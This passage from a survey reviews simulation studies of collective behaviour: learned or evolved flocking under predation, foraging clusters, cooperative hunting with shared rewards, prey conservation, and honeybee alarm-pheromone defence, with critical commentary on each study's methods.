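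The researchers then replaced the artificial attacks with four evolving predators that chased 100 prey. Without a further advantage for groups, the prey dispersed, even after 10,000 generations in a longer test. When the researchers set the chance of a successful attack to 1 divided by the number of prey within 30 units of the target, including the target, the prey grouped within 400 generations. An average prey then had about 26 others nearby, compared with about 4 without this rule. Even with the rule, the prey grouped only if the predators were faster than they were, because they could outrun predators that were not.

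Olson and colleagues interpret this as the evolution of a selfish herd, but the rule is nearly the same as the one for confusion. It reduces the number of successful attacks as well as shifting them onto prey at the edge. A prey that joins a cluster makes its neighbours safer too. The experiment with attacks from outside is better evidence for the selfish herd, because the number of deaths there did not depend on what the prey did.

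The artificial predator had no body, so the prey could not see it and flee. The researchers examined one evolved network from each of the 100 runs with attacks from outside. Most networks used a single sensor pointing forwards. The agent kept turning in one direction until the sensor detected another prey, then moved ahead until that prey was out of view. This kept most groups together, although the sensor did not detect the neighbour's heading or exact distance. A few networks also used a rear sensor, which appeared to turn the agent towards the middle of the group.

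These prey responded to one another. But both studies by Olson's group measured how crowded the prey were, and neither reports alignment. The results explain why prey might stay together, but not why they would travel in parallel.

### Fish that distract the predator

Hahn and colleagues built dilution into their predator, which chooses at random among nearby fish and then follows its target for a while. A fish alone near the predator is always the target, while one with four companions has a 1 in 5 chance of being chosen. The predator usually swims as fast as the fish but occasionally leaps forward. Without the leaps, a fish could escape for good by turning away.

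One fish out of ten learned at a time, and after each episode the program copied its policy to the others. In one version the fish chose among five turning angles, and in another they could turn by any amount. Both versions produced groups similar in density to boids, though the fish varied more in heading. When the predator approached, the group moved off together and left a few fish behind. These dropped away until the predator caught one that had become isolated.

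When every fish turned directly away from the predator, individual fish lived longer and the predator made fewer catches overall than when they schooled. Hahn and colleagues propose that schooling is a Nash equilibrium, because a fish that leaves while all the others stay together is more likely to become the target. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated.

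The comparison is plausible, but they did not test it. They would need to put a single fleeing fish into a school to see whether it dies sooner than the rest, and a single schooling fish among fleeing ones. If the schooling fish did worse than the others, universal fleeing would be stable too, and the game would be closer to a stag hunt, in which learners can get stuck in the poorer of two stable outcomes. The learning method may also simply have failed to find a better policy. In Aquarium, Kölle and colleagues' learners were likewise worse at escaping than prey that followed a rule to turn directly away from the predator.

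To check whether the fish were only fleeing in the same direction, Hahn and colleagues fixed the predator in one place. The fish still formed a group, as far from the predator as possible, and circled around one another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a square with wrap-around edges, only one point is farthest from the predator. Fish that ignored one another would also end up there, and since they can't stop swimming, they would have to circle.

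The comparison with fish that simply turned away from the predator is more informative. With 40 fish and a moving predator, those fish were often outside any cluster, whereas fewer fish with learned policies were on their own. The fish with learned policies therefore probably did more than flee, but the comparison doesn't show what they were responding to.

*Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ivanov and Palamas, 2022) made the predator's attention more predictable. When at least two prey are in view, the predator chases the one that came into view last, so a hunted prey can escape by leading it towards others. The prey have solid bodies, so crowding slows them down, and their top speed is 20% below the predator's. They gain 0.5 points for food, lose 1 for being caught, and lose 0.5 for hitting a wall.

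The study compares prey that see only their surroundings (local sight) with prey that also always know the predator's position and movement (global sight). It tests groups of 15 and 60 after a million training steps. According to the results section, prey with local sight grouped almost perfectly but earned less reward, while those with global sight generally stayed apart and were caught least. The conclusion states the opposite, that prey with local sight were solitary and those with global sight grouped, so the study leaves unclear how knowledge of the predator affects grouping.

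Ivanov and Palamas also conclude that dilution alone is enough for groups to form. However, their predator always switched targets in the same way, and they did not train prey against a predator that stayed with its first target, so they can't separate the effect of switching from the general benefit of having more prey around.

### Survival pressure alone

Li and colleagues did not build any advantage for groups into the reward or the predators. Their three predators and ten prey all had the same top speed, and each could see the whole wrap-around square.

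During training, the alignment between nearest neighbours rose from 0.65, the level expected by chance, to 0.82, while the distance between them fell only from 22% to 19% of the maximum possible distance.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

- **Predators.** Prey trained without predators did not flock, and both measures stayed at their starting values. With one predator instead of three, flocking developed slightly more slowly.
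- **Speed.** When the predators' top speed was 5/3 of the prey's, alignment reached 0.85 and distance fell to 18%. When the prey were faster by the same ratio, distance fell to about 17%.
- **Sight.** When agents could see only a third as far, alignment reached just 0.75 and distance fell only to about 20.5%.

Training without predators is an important control because those prey still bumped into one another and were still penalized for every push and turn. Collisions and movement penalties are therefore not enough to explain flocking. The test of sight range is harder to interpret, because a shorter range hides both neighbours and predators.

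Some of Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict the attack-mode study. In that study, prey dispersed unless the success of an attack depended on crowding, and they never grouped when they could outrun the predators. Li and colleagues had no rule linking attack success to crowding, yet their prey moved closest together when they were faster than the predators.

The two studies may have measured different things. Li and colleagues' prey changed mainly in alignment, which the attack-mode study didn't report. Their prey also stayed in the simulation after being captured, whereas captured prey in the other study were permanently removed. Only an experiment that combined the two designs could show which difference matters.

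The predators also developed recognisable tactics. They often headed for the middle of a flock, scattered it, and then chased the prey that had become isolated. They caught many prey at the edge of the flock. In one scene, a predator slowed down and seemed to lose its target when the prey it was chasing joined a flock. Li and colleagues call this confusion. It is potentially more interesting than confusion produced by a formula, because they did not program it into the predator. But they illustrate these behaviours with single scenes and don't count how often they occurred, and a predator may slow down for other reasons.

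Li and colleagues did not measure whether prey in flocks were caught less often than prey that stayed apart. Flocking may have helped, since training selects actions that the critic predicts will reduce losses, but Hahn and colleagues found that fish can learn to form a group that survives less well. Li and colleagues suggest that the flocks may be largely passive, with predators squeezing the prey together and lining them up.

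For experiments in a walled enclosure, the researchers replaced the learning predators with ones that always rushed at the nearest prey, to speed up learning. When prey lost 0.1 points for touching a wall, they learned to swirl around the enclosure. Without the penalty, they flocked much as before, except that they gathered along the walls.

Li and colleagues suggest that swirling lets prey keep moving to avoid predators without leaving a confined area. Mi and colleagues support this with evidence from their version of the model, in which the critic predicted lower rewards close to the walls, and higher rewards for swirling prey at their actual positions than at the nearest point on a wall.

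### Following neighbours or fleeing to the same place

Mi and colleagues tried to find out what makes such prey flock. They first applied SHAP to 50 prey over 500 time steps. SHAP divides a network's output among its inputs according to how much each one contributes. The relative position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on how sharply a prey turned. The prey's observations had little effect on how hard they pushed forward, and the prey still formed compact groups when the researchers fixed this force at its maximum.

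SHAP describes how a network uses its inputs, but it can't show what the flock depends on. In Mi and colleagues' retraining tests, removing neighbours' orientations did not hinder alignment or collective behaviour, but removing relative positions eliminated coordination. Those positions may have included the predators', so the tests don't show whether the prey follow one another.

Their maps of the learned policy suggest that the predators matter most. The prey gathered on lines equally far from the two nearest predators. These lines are the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the space into one cell for each predator. The prey also moved along these boundaries and followed them as they shifted with the predators.

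Mi and colleagues held the predators still for 100 time steps, let them hunt for 50, and then held them still again. The prey settled at an average distance of about 0.05 from the nearest boundary, drifted away during the hunt, and returned afterwards. Groups that followed the rules of Reynolds, Vicsek or Couzin stayed about 0.10 away. The learned prey also returned faster than these groups after a sudden push. When the predators were twice as fast as the prey, the prey strayed further and took longer to return.

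Geometry explains why the boundary attracts prey. Suppose two predators are 2 units apart. A prey on the line between them, 0.6 units from the left one, becomes safer by moving right until it reaches the midpoint, where both predators are 1 unit away. If it goes further, it will be less than 1 unit from the right predator. From the midpoint, it can still get farther from both predators by moving along the boundary, at right angles to the line between them. After 1 unit, it is √2, or about 1.4, units from each predator.

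Two prey that ignore each other but flee in this way on the same side of the midpoint will end up close together and moving in the same direction. Fleeing from a single predator can have the same effect. Hahn and colleagues' fish, which faced one predator in a wrap-around square, formed lines where moving on would have brought them back towards it from the other side. Li and colleagues' flocks, which also developed with one predator, may have formed in a similar way.

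The main evidence against this explanation is that trained prey still align when the predators are gone. Li and colleagues observed this, and so did Mi and colleagues in their version, where the prey also moved closer together, but only when predators were present. This suggests that the prey gather in response to the predators' positions, while some of the alignment comes from the learned policy itself.

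That alignment need not be a response to neighbours, because the network's input in the test without predators did not clearly represent their absence. The network has six slots for predators, and the program fills empty slots with zeros. Prey trained with three visible predators always had real positions in three of the slots. When the researchers removed the predators, all six slots contained zeros, which never happened in training. A relative position of zero also means that a predator is exactly where the prey is.

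If every prey's network receives the same unfamiliar input, the prey might all turn towards the same compass direction. Li and colleagues' flocks headed in different directions, but this doesn't rule out a shared preference, because those flocks formed with predators around, and predators in different places could have sent them different ways. Mi and colleagues found that their analysis gave different weights to the horizontal and vertical parts of a predator's relative position, although neither direction is special in this world. They attribute this partly to a directional bias in the training data. Such a bias would make a shared preference for one direction more likely.

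In contrast, the evolved prey in the attack-mode study grouped with no visible predator to flee from, and their networks show how they followed one another. Prey under attack can therefore form groups by responding to their neighbours. For the trained prey, fleeing to the same boundary explains much of why they were close together, but the cause of their alignment remains uncertain.

Researchers could test whether trained prey have learned to follow one another by releasing one alone, without predators, many times and with different starting headings. If it always turned towards the same compass direction, a whole group could align without any prey responding to another. If it had no preferred direction alone but turned to match a companion's course, that would be good evidence of learned following.

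## Groups formed by searching for food and hunting

Animals may stay near others to find food as well as for safety, because a neighbour can be a clue to where food is. But the neighbour may also have just eaten everything there. Whether foragers learn to group therefore depends on how far they can see, how quickly food returns and how far away it is. Predators have the further difficulty that their prey flees.

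### Following successful foragers

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues study foragers that search for hidden targets in a wrap-around square 50 units wide. At each step, an agent moves 1 unit, either straight ahead or in a new random direction. If it comes within 0.5 units of a target, it collects the target and earns a reward of 1. The target then stays empty for a time τ, but in the "cooperative" version it is empty only for the agent that collected it, while in the competitive version it is empty for all agents.

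Each agent sees only other agents, within a cone 45° wide and up to a distance r_v. An agent that has found a target is visibly marked for a time τ_R. An agent can distinguish only three situations: it sees no agents, only unmarked agents, or at least one marked agent. It also counts its steps since its last turn. Each agent learns its own policy by Projective Simulation, the table-based method, over 10,000 episodes of 5,000 steps, with the targets in new places each episode.

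With 50 agents and 100 targets, short-range vision was useless. The agents earned about as much per step as an agent that had trained alone and blind. At a certain visual range, earnings jumped to a higher level and stayed there. In the cooperative version with τ = 4 and τ_R = 9, this happened at about 6 units, where the agents switched from one strategy to another:

- **Solitary search.** The agent mostly goes straight, but is more likely to turn about τ steps after its last turn. A turn at that point gives it a chance of returning to a target it has emptied once the target has refilled.
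- **Collective search.** The agent turns at almost every step until it sees a recent finder, and then heads straight for it.

An agent that keeps turning covers little distance but sees in many directions. Its cone of vision spans an eighth of a circle, so if it turns at random, any given neighbour falls within the cone about once in eight steps.

Other agents rarely see a brief mark in time, although the finder is still next to its target. A longer mark is easier to see, but the finder may have wandered off. The paper is not consistent about how the length of the marking affects the switch. In groups of 50, longer marking moved the jump in earnings to shorter visual ranges, but in groups of 25 it hardly changed the range at which agents began to cluster.

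The agents were scattered as if at random when they searched alone, with a Clark–Evans index of about 1, and clustered when they searched collectively. Just before the switch to collective search, they were spaced unusually evenly. At those ranges an agent often sees others, but most are unmarked, and it has learned to turn when it sees them. The agents therefore spread out until following finders becomes worthwhile.

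Agents in the competitive version needed a longer visual range before they clustered, and at intermediate ranges they kept further apart than agents that did not compete. In the competitive version, a target that one agent had found was empty for all of them until it refilled, so following a nearby finder was useless. Following helped only when the finder was so far away that the target might have refilled by the time the follower arrived.

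The agents in these clusters aren't attracted to company in general. In the collective strategy, an agent treats an unmarked neighbour much as it treats empty space. Without targets, no agent would be marked, and the same policy would presumably make them wander at random. By contrast, the foragers of Chaturvedi and colleagues gathered even when there was no food. In training, their neighbours were also competitors, because a patch yielded the same amount of food at each step however many foragers were feeding, and they split it equally.

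Those foragers gathered more tightly when their reserves were low. To test whether the network's record of its reserves affected this, Chaturvedi and colleagues used two foragers and fixed some of the network's internal values at levels typical of low reserves. The foragers then gathered sooner. Because the researchers changed these values directly, the result is better evidence that hunger strengthens the attraction than a correlation would be.

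### Why the switch is abrupt

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues explain the switch by comparing how long each strategy takes, on average, to find the next target. For an agent searching alone, the time is roughly

T_alone = (1 / 2rρ) × (1 − 0.64 r/τ)

Here r is the radius of a target and ρ is the number of targets per unit area. An agent moving straight ahead sweeps a strip of width 2r, so it meets a target after travelling about 1/(2rρ) units. The second factor is a small saving from targets that refill nearby. For an agent using the collective strategy, the time is roughly

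T_together = (2 / πρ) × [ln(τ/λ) + ℓ/λ]

The distance λ is how close a wandering agent must come to a target to detect the cue, roughly the agent's visual range. The length ℓ accounts for failed approaches and is larger if agents often miss the target they are heading for.

If the square contains 20 targets, with r = 0.5, τ = 10 and ℓ = 5, searching alone takes about 121 steps, while the collective strategy takes about 172 if λ is 4 and 67 if λ is 8. The two strategies take equally long when λ is about 5.5. Earnings need not change much below this value, because the agents keep searching alone until the collective strategy becomes faster.

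The model explains why the switch occurs better than where it occurs. Both times are inversely proportional to the target density ρ, so ρ cancels out when they are compared. In the simulations, however, adding targets moved the switch to longer visual ranges. The model reproduces this only with a larger ℓ, and the researchers chose the values of ℓ (5 and 8) instead of deriving them. They present the model as an account of the mechanism, not a precise prediction, partly because it assumes sparser targets than most of their simulations had.

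To test whether the switch is a true phase transition, which would become perfectly sharp as the system grew without limit, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues simulated larger and larger groups at fixed densities of agents and targets. They counted an agent as part of a cluster if it had at least five neighbours within 2.5 units, and measured how much the visual range had to increase for the share of runs with clusters to rise from 10% to 90%. This interval narrowed in larger systems, but towards about 0.09 units instead of zero, and they therefore call the change a crossover. The 0.09 figure is extrapolated from groups of limited size, so it depends on the curve they fitted.

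Near the threshold, which approached 6.2 units in large systems, the same trained policies either produced clusters or left the agents dispersed, depending on where the agents started.

### Near food and distant food

The distance to food can also determine what kind of group forms. In *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents*, López-Incera, Ried and colleagues (2020) placed 60 agents close together on a ring of 500 positions. In each trial, an agent has 50 moves to reach food it cannot detect, and at each move it either continues in the same direction or turns around. It can detect other agents up to 6 positions away. In front and behind separately, it detects whether there are no neighbours, one or two, or at least three, and whether most of them are approaching or moving away.

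The researchers trained separate groups with food at different distances from the centre of the starting area:

| | Food 4 positions away | Food 21 positions away |
|---|---|---|
| Learned response | Move towards the side with more neighbours | Go the same way as the neighbours |
| Type of group | Compact, without a common direction | Aligned, sometimes split into two groups moving apart |
| Over 5,000 moves | Stays together | Loses members until it dissolves |
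| Path of one agent | Like a random walk | Short moves mixed with long straight runs |

On a ring, an agent could reach distant food by always going straight. To make the task harder, the researchers gave every agent a 50% chance of being turned around every five steps. Agents trained without sight of one another learned to go straight, but only about a third of them reached food 21 positions away. In a dense aligned swarm, an agent facing the wrong way sees its neighbours coming towards it and turns back with a probability of 0.97. Since the agents don't all lose their direction at once, the majority keeps the swarm on course. Alignment was useful here because the imposed turns made each agent's own sense of direction unreliable.

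The compact groups are harder to explain as a benefit to their members. López-Incera and colleagues point out that when food lies inside the starting area, other agents are often already there, so agents learn to join the crowd. But almost all agents reached the nearby food from the first trial, before they had learned anything, so crowding can't have raised their success rate. Arriving early didn't earn them more reward either. Projective Simulation strengthens the responses that precede a reward, so the agents may have learned to join crowds simply because crowds were usually near the food.

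Some animals seem to search by a Lévy walk, in which very long straight runs are rare but much more common than in an ordinary random walk. Researchers disagree about whether animals evolved this pattern as a search strategy, and the paths of the aligned agents bear on that debate. A Lévy walk was the best match for 14% of 600 simulated paths from aligned swarms, and a mixture of short moves (2.7 positions on average) and long runs (about 75) was the best match for 85%, though even the best-matching models often fitted the paths poorly. No agent had learned either pattern as such. Agents made long runs while travelling with the swarm and short moves after dropping out of it.

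### Learning to hunt together

Predators can also gain from one another's presence. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents acquire Flocking and Symbiotic Behaviour in Simulated Ecosystems*, Sunehag, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained prey, mid-level predators and top predators together. Each agent learned independently, and none was rewarded for coordinating. They report flocking and partnerships between species, in a three-dimensional world with tens of agents and a grid world with up to thousands.

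Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues ran a narrower experiment in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* to test when predators begin to take different roles. Biologists define collaborative hunting as hunting in which animals do different, complementary things, such as one lion chasing the prey while another blocks its escape route. The researchers trained one, two or three predators in a square arena, where they had 30 seconds to catch a single prey that was also learning. The predators' acceleration was 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's. For each catch, either the predator that made it or every predator received 1 point. The penalty for leaving the arena was 1 point. Each agent had its own network, which received the positions and velocities of all the other agents as input.

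A single predator at least as fast as the prey succeeded in 99% of hunts, so it hardly needed help. A slow predator rarely succeeded alone, and adding predators greatly raised the success rate. Because more predators have more chances to catch the prey even without coordinating, Tsutsui and colleagues calculated the success rate expected if each predator hunted independently. For example, if one predator succeeds in 20% of hunts, two independent ones should succeed in 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Groups of slow predators succeeded much more often than the calculated rate, except for pairs in which only the catcher earned the reward.

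The researchers then compared maps of where each agent spent its time. In pairs that did not share the reward, both predators' maps closely resembled the prey's, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78, so both were chasing. In pairs that shared the reward, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01. One predator chased while the other stayed in particular areas and blocked the prey's path. With three predators, sharing made little difference to success. Even predators rewarded only for their own catches sometimes used the edge of the arena and the other predators' movements to cut off the prey.

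Two details of the test weaken these results. A hunt counted as successful even if the prey left the arena, which trained prey sometimes did under pressure, so not every success was a catch. The ten random seeds varied the starting positions of the test hunts, not the training, so it is unclear how often a newly trained team would divide the work in the same way.

Tsutsui and colleagues also had ten people steer the prey with a joystick, in place of the trained agent, for 50 hunts in each condition. Larger groups of predators again caught the prey more often and faster. People evaded capture less often than the trained prey had, even though their movements put the predators in situations unlike those in training. A lone predator sometimes behaved oddly, such as by staying in one place, but groups rarely did.

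### Does sharing the catch help?

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Sharing is Not Needed*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing. They trained groups of predators with critics that see all agents, the method of Lowe and colleagues. The predators earned a reward only for a kill, and moving cost them points. The researchers varied how unequally the predators divided the reward. Each share was proportional to

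(d + 1 − k)⁻ˢ

where d is a predator's distance from the kill, k is the smallest possible distance between two agents, and s is a "selfish index". If s is 0, everyone receives the same. If s is very large, the nearest predator takes everything.

Predators killed more prey when the division was more selfish. Selfish groups also improved as they grew, while groups that shared equally did not. When movement carried even a small penalty, predators that shared equally almost stopped moving because each could collect its share while the others did the work, which economists call free-riding.

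The two studies define sharing differently. Tsutsui and colleagues gave every predator the full reward for a catch, whereas Zhao and colleagues divided a fixed reward among the predators. Suppose an effort reduces a predator's reward by 0.05 points but raises the group's chance of a catch from 40% to 50%. If every predator receives 1 point for a catch, the effort gains it 0.1 points on average, which outweighs the penalty. If six predators split 1 point, the effort gains it only about 0.017 points, which is less than the penalty. Movement also carried no penalty in the first study, which removed the main reason for free-riding.

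Zhao and colleagues took selfish predators that already coordinated well and trained them for another 60,000 episodes with equal sharing. The predators killed fewer prey afterwards, even when movement carried no penalty, so free-riding to save effort can't fully explain the decline. Equal sharing probably also makes it harder for a predator to learn which of its actions helped, because it gets the same reward whether or not it contributed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that coordination under equal sharing is not a Nash equilibrium. The decline doesn't prove this, because noisy updates can also make learners drift away from an equilibrium.

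### Why roles diverge

If all predators get the same reward, it may seem odd that they don't all learn the same behaviour. The reason is that the best action for one depends on what the others do. In the following example, two predators share the reward, and the table gives their chance of a catch:

| | Partner chases | Partner blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chase | 40% | 80% |
| Block | 80% | 10% |

Each predator here does best by taking the role its partner doesn't, whereas in the stag hunt each hunter does best by matching its partner. Two untrained predators that choose at random each chase half the time. At that rate, chasing succeeds in 60% of hunts and blocking in 45%, so both start to chase more. Once one predator chases in more than about 64% of hunts, its partner does better by blocking. If one happens to block slightly more often, chasing becomes more rewarding for the other, and as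 the other chases more, blocking becomes more rewarding for the first. The difference grows until one always chases and the other always blocks.

If only the catcher earns the reward, a blocker gains nothing from its partner's catches. This fits the behaviour of the pairs that did not share rewards, in which both predators chased.

Agents keep the same roles only if they differ in some lasting way. Giving each agent its own network is enough, because each can then adapt to the others' habits. Agents that share one network can still divide the work by position, with the agent closest to the prey chasing it, for example, but their roles then change whenever their positions do. The predators in Tsutsui and colleagues' study had separate networks and usually kept their roles, though they could swap them when necessary.

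In *Collective learning and manifold behaviors in predator groups*, Hoover, Satterfield and colleagues (2026) simulated a food chain of three species. The predators began without any skill and developed lasting differences in how they controlled their speed, explored and turned. Several of these styles earned an individual about the same amount of energy, but the group's success depended on the combination of styles, including how members divided up the space and how much each influenced the group's direction.

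When Hoover and colleagues replaced members of a group with equally capable predators from other groups, the group's total energy intake fell sharply. One possible reason is a poor mix of roles. In the table above, two competent predators that each learned to chase in their own pairs succeed in only 40% of hunts together. Alternatively, a newcomer may fill the right role but not respond to its new partners in the way they rely on. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing a member with an outsider of the same style. If the group still did badly, a poor mix of roles could not be the whole explanation.

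### Keeping prey for later

Predators that hunt well can eat all their prey and then starve. The problem is worse with several predators, because one may eat the prey that another spares. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource they all need.

In *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ritz, Ratke and colleagues (2021) trained predators to hunt prey that flee by a fixed rule. A prey animal reproduces only if no predator is near, enough time has passed since it last reproduced, and the population is below a limit. A catch earns 10 points, which all predators within a certain distance split equally. In some experiments, predators die if they catch too little.

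In one experiment with two predators and at most six prey, the predators' learning went through three stages. At first they could hardly hunt, and all the prey survived. Then they hunted well and left none. Finally they kept about two prey alive until the end of the episode. They also came to alternate between moving fast and waiting, which suggests that they held back when prey were scarce. This pattern is better evidence of restraint than the study's main score, which counts an episode as successful "herding" if between one and ten prey are alive at the end. Predators that were merely slow or clumsy could achieve that too.

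The predators' restraint in eating prey depended on how soon they would starve. When there were few prey at the start, predators with little time before starvation ate them immediately, while those with more time kept a herd.

Restraint may not have been the best policy for the reward the predators were trained on. The discount γ was 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. If a herd takes longer than that to double, eating prey now is worth more than leaving them to breed. In tests with a single predator, prey had to wait 100 to 300 steps between births, yet the predator still kept a herd. A predator that could catch prey at will should have eaten them. Perhaps the last few prey were hard to catch, or training never found the greedier policy. Ritz and colleagues suggest that a predator learns not to wipe out the prey partly from seeing others eat the last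 of them, since its own rewards then stop too.

The researchers also made the predators slower to see whether they would hunt together. Because two predators split the reward, each gains from joint hunting only if the pair catches prey more than twice as fast as one predator alone, which is more likely when a lone predator can barely catch anything. The prey's top speed was 0.08. With five prey at the start and the smallest distance for sharing a reward, reducing the predators' speed from 0.05 to 0.03 raised the proportion of catches with both predators nearby from 40% to 97%. Increasing the sharing distance also raised this proportion, but that is weaker evidence of joint hunting because a larger circle is more likely to include a second predator by chance. Being near a catch also doesn't show that the two predators did different things.

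Three predators were harder to train, and all three were present at no more than 59% of catches even in the most favourable setting. When they shared one network, they hunted together slightly less often but caught about as many prey.

### Whether hunting together needs high-level cognition

Birds, reptiles and fish take different roles when hunting in groups, although some biologists have argued that this requires a large brain and perhaps theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and intentions to others. Tsutsui and colleagues argue that a learned mapping from situations to actions is enough, because the predators in their study divided the work without any built-in mechanism for modelling other minds.

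The paper's reviewers objected that a network without an explicit model of its partners may still have learned an implicit one, stored in its weights. In reply, Tsutsui and colleagues narrowed their claim from high-level cognition in general to theory of mind, and said their agents certainly did not infer mental states. That is plausible, but they did not test what the networks had learned about their partners.

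The researchers found that the internal activity of predators that shared rewards varied with the distances between predators and prey, and that hand-written rules based on distances produced similar hunts. This shows that such rules can produce this hunting behaviour, but not that the networks used them. After the review, the researchers removed wording that implied distance information caused the behaviour. They could test whether it does by changing the relevant internal values, as Chaturvedi and colleagues did for hunger.

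If these agents have no theory of mind, they show that a system can divide roles in a hunt without one. An animal may still solve the same problem in a more sophisticated way, so the result doesn't establish how chimpanzees hunt. The predators in Zhao and colleagues' study also learned to block the prey's path, but they learned with critics that took account of what their partners would do, which the researchers liken to a primitive theory of mind.

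The simulated hunters also had advantages that animals lack. Tsutsui and colleagues gave them exact positions and velocities in an open arena and a million practice hunts. Each hunt could last up to 30 seconds, so the practice could amount to almost a year of continuous hunting. An animal that hunts occasionally and goes hungry when it fails may not be able to learn by a method that needs so much practice.

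Better evidence would come from situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour. For instance, researchers could add a screen that hides the prey from one hunter but not from its partner, without changing any distances. A partner that follows a rule based only on distances should behave as before. If the partner instead compensated for what the other hunter could not see, and did so the first time the screen appeared, a simple distance rule would not be enough to explain its behaviour.

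## Learned defence and protection of others

A predator that blocks an escape route can share in the catch, but a honeybee that stings a mammal dies, because its barbed stinger stays in the skin and tears out of its body. Learning by reward strengthens whatever actions bring more reward, so it may seem unlikely to produce agents that give up their lives or their food for others. Whether it does depends on whose welfare the reward counts or, in simulated evolution, whose survival carries a behaviour into the next generation:

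| Whose welfare counts | Example | What the protector gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | An animal keeps watch and warns the group | Feeding time |
| The group's | A honeybee stings a predator | Its life |
| A relative's | A parent gives food to its young | Energy |
| Another agent's freedom to act | A helper keeps pursuers away from another agent | Little or nothing |

An agent that learns from the group's reward may still gain reward from behaviour that ends its simulated life.

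In all the learning experiments below, the agents had to discover that protecting others was beneficial. The simulated robots in Sanoubari (2019), *Go Big or Go Home*, instead follow a programmed rule to attack a light source together once one answers another's call.

### Stinging for the colony

A honeybee's stinger releases an alarm scent that attracts other bees and makes them more likely to sting. López-Incera, Nouvian and colleagues measured this response in live bees in *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation* (2021). They waved a black ostrich feather in front of a hive, collected the bees that attacked it, and later placed each bee alone in a small arena with a rotating, leather-covered dummy. Before each test they put up to seven freshly pulled stingers on the dummy, as if other bees had already stung it.

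The researchers tested 756 bees from three colonies. About 20% stung the dummy when it carried no stingers, and the share rose steadily to about 60% when it carried seven. One colony was more aggressive than another overall, but the scent had a similar effect on all three.

Seven stingers give off only a little scent, so to reach higher concentrations the researchers tested another 384 bees with a synthetic version of its main ingredient. Stinging increased with concentration up to 25%, then fell at 50% and 100%. The fall is statistically significant, but its exact shape is uncertain because only two doses were above the peak.

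To find out why bees might respond in this way, López-Incera and colleagues trained 100 simulated bees by Projective Simulation, the table-based learning method. In each attack, each bee in turn decides once whether to sting. If a bee can see that the predator is leaving, it goes by sight. Otherwise, it senses which of nine ranges the scent level falls into. Every sting adds one unit of scent and kills the bee that stings. The predator kills one bee per step until enough stings drive it away.

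All the bees share one table of responses. After each attack, they receive a reward equal to the share of the colony still alive:

R = (N − s − q) / N

Here N is the number of bees, s the number that stung and q the number the predator killed. Each choice made during the attack gains weight in proportion to R and to the number of bees that made it. Suppose three bees sting and one holds back at one scent level, and 47 of the 100 bees survive, so R = 0.47. Stinging at that level then gains 3 × 0.47 = 1.41, and holding back gains 0.47. Even harmful choices gain some weight, so the colony improves only because attacks with more survivors add more weight.

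In an earlier version of the study, López-Incera and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known best answer. The predator always flees after 26 stings, and it kills all 100 bees if none of them sting. The best response is for the first 26 bees to sting and the rest to hold back. Those 26 die from stinging and the predator kills another 26 in the meantime, so 48 survive. If one of the first 26 holds back, the next bee has to take its place, which gives the predator time to kill one more and leaves 47.

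After 80,000 attacks, trained colonies kept about 47 bees alive on average. Without forgetting in the table, only about 22 survived, because a response that happened to be common early in training could keep gaining weight just by being common. The task also suited the bees' senses, because one of the nine scent ranges starts at exactly 26 units, which let them detect when to stop.

If each bee had its own table and learned only from its own survival, it would do best never to sting, because stinging always kills it. The shared table rules out bees that leave the stinging to others, much as the shared genome ruled out selfish prey in Olson and colleagues' study of predator confusion. López-Incera and colleagues justify the shared table by noting that genes mix during reproduction, so a colony passes on its average response. The model can therefore show which response serves a colony best,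 but not why bees that avoid stinging don't take over.

### Why stinging rises and then falls

López-Incera and colleagues then gave the colonies predators that needed between 16 and 40 stings, and changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Effect on the trained bees |
|---|---|
| More false alarms | Sting less when there is no scent; similar peak |
| Only weak predators, which flee after 7 to 16 stings | Stop stinging at a lower concentration |
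| Tough predators less common than weak ones | Sting less at high concentrations |
| Bees take longer to see that the predator is leaving | Sting less at high concentrations |
| Bees detect the predator before it reaches the nest | Sting less overall, but more survive |

The rise comes mainly from false alarms, in which something disturbs the colony but there is no predator. If a bee stings during a false alarm, the colony loses that bee and gains nothing. Colonies trained without false alarms were likely to sting even when there was no scent. When 60% of disturbances were false alarms, the bees were much less likely to sting at first, but this likelihood rose steeply as the scent built up.

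In this model, a high concentration of scent is a good sign of a real attack. During a false alarm, the bees see after about ten steps that there is no threat and stop relying on the scent, which can hardly have risen above ten units by then. In a real attack it can rise much higher.

How long the response stays high depends on the toughest predator the colony meets. The bees keep stinging until the scent reaches a level at which any predator they know should have fled. Weak predators have little effect on this level because the bees can stop when they see one leave.

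One of two explanations for the fall is that a strong scent acts as a stop signal. A predator that has been stung enough still needs time to get away, and bees that sting it during that time die needlessly. In support of this, bees learned to sting less at high concentrations when they needed 20 steps instead of 10 to see the predator leaving.

The other explanation is that bees have no useful experience of such concentrations. When the simulated bees saw at once that the predator was leaving, they stung with a probability of about 0.95 at every scent level they encountered. They never encountered the highest levels, so the table kept its starting probability of 0.5 there. The curve falls here too, but only because of the starting value the researchers chose. Similarly, natural selection could not shape real bees' response to concentrations that never occur in nature. Measuring the scent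 during attacks on wild colonies would help to decide between the explanations, since bees can evolve to treat a high concentration as a stop signal only if they sometimes encounter it.

Petrov, Hajnal and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting individual characteristics from population data reveals a negative social effect*, placed 1 to 15 live bees in an arena with a dummy and counted the stingers left in the dummy. From these counts they estimated how likely a bee was to sting after a given number of others had stung. With two bees, for example, the chance that neither stings is (1 − r₀)², where r₀ is the chance that a bee stings before there is any scent. If 64% of pairs left no stingers, r₀ would be 0.2.

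At the same scent level, bees in larger groups were less likely to sting. This trend appeared in all three sets of data, but was statistically significant only in the set that covered the most group sizes. The simulated bees could not have learned this response, because they do not sense the size of their group. A reward for the colony's survival might well favour it, though, because if six stings are enough, 60% of a group of 10 must sting, but only 30% of a group of 20.

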